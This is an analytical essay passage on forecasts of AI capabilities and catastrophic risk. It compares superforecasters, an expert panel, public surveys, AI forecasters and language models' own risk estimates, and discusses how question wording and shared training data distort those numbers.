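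Superforecasters' record on AI capabilities is a good reason to trust them less on that subject. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. They usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which may work badly for AI. Some researchers think instead that the forecasters made a single mistake, which affected their answers to many related questions and may not last.

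The record supports a smaller adjustment to forecasts of catastrophe. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI more than quadruples if advanced AI arrives by 2070. That would raise it from 0.38% to over 1.5%, about half of the experts' unconditional 3%. The sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century. They doubted that it would have goals that led to extinction, that it could kill everyone, and that society would fail to stop it, and a score on a mathematics test is almost no evidence on any of these points.

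More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The 2030 answers will be a better test of who foresaw the pace of AI, but a forecaster who was right about the pace could still be wrong about the danger.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's larger and longer project, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. Ezra Karger compares this kind of work to surveys that have tracked economists' expectations since the 1960s (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Unlike a single survey, repeated questions can show whether people change their minds as evidence comes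 in.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, so they were not less worried than experts about every AI risk. The tournament's two groups disagreed much more about catastrophes that would kill 10% of humanity, which is about 16 million times as many people as the survey's threshold of 50 deaths.

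The experts' 10% estimate for the larger catastrophe by 2100 under rapid AI progress is probably more relevant than their 2% estimate under slow progress. In the slow scenario, as the institute described it in 2025, AI in 2030 would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems. That already looks out of date. The 10% is close to the 12% that the tournament's experts gave for the same outcome in 2022. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both groups have read much of the same literature and many of the experts had probably seen earlier surveys.

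### How much the wording matters

The institute found an extreme example in a survey of the public. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The two versions differed in format and examples, so either might have caused the change. People without much practice apparently find it hard to express very small probabilities as percentages, and may choose 5% to mean "unlikely".

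Experts may be less suggestible, but they are probably not immune. The tournament gave its participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. The experts' estimate of 3% could partly reflect that list. But the superforecasters ended up far lower, so the list did not determine everyone's answer.

The worried participants in the 2023 study gave different answers to two versions of a question about how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused a series of increasingly deadly disasters. Their median estimate was 37% in a ten-minute version and 17% in a more detailed version that took them about an hour. The first was well above their usual estimate, and the second was below it. Such disasters could be a sign that AI is dangerous, but they could also frighten governments into acting, and participants may have thought more about governments when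 they had more time.

Researchers can also misreport what they asked. The expert panel's first survey asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute initially presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who answered 23% might be sure that most panellists would choose something slower. The institute corrected its wording after critics objected, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

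The panel of 272 experts put 18 risks above 10%. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining these estimates, because the categories overlap. A reader who treated the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would wrongly conclude that at least one catastrophe was 85% likely.

This suggests that it matters little whether a sceptic says 0.1% or 0.01%. It doesn't explain the gap between the sceptics and the worried participants in 2023, since both groups answered the same questions in percentages.

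### Estimates by AI systems

Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of various sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%, which is consistent with the expert panel's range of 1% to 5% for a similar event. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5%. They also forecast much smaller losses, which are common enough for people to check the forecasts.

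The AI forecasters learned about AI risk from what people have written, so they did not reach this result independently, and it is less valuable as a second opinion. Astral Codex Ten reports two further reasons for caution. About a year earlier, AI forecasters had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would affect the chance of another, than on ordinary ones. When told to assume that AI will advance quickly, they also raise all their AI-related estimates without really working out the implications. The institute is testing their grasp of cause and effect with a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a game many times and change one thing.

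In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk took the question word for word from a survey of AI researchers.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
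| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The question has no deadline and covers more than mass death, so the models' 10% does not conflict with the lower figure from the AI forecasters. The models agree closely about something that divides the people who build them, most likely because they learned from much of the same text and had similar training afterwards. They referred to experts, surveys or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. If a model would answer about 10% whether the true risk was high or low, its answer has a Bayes factor of 1, so even 241 such answers provide no evidence about the risk.

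Kauk found two patterns that are harder to dismiss as copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best guess but allowed for worse possibilities. These patterns might be early signs of judgement, but developers also train expensive models differently. If the models were judging the danger from their own growing abilities, newer ones might be expected to give higher estimates than older ones, but they did not.

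Kauk suggests testing whether models still give such estimates when developers leave the published ones out of their training data. If a model still gave 10%, that would be some evidence that it wasn't just repeating published figures, though it would still have learned from human arguments about what to fear.
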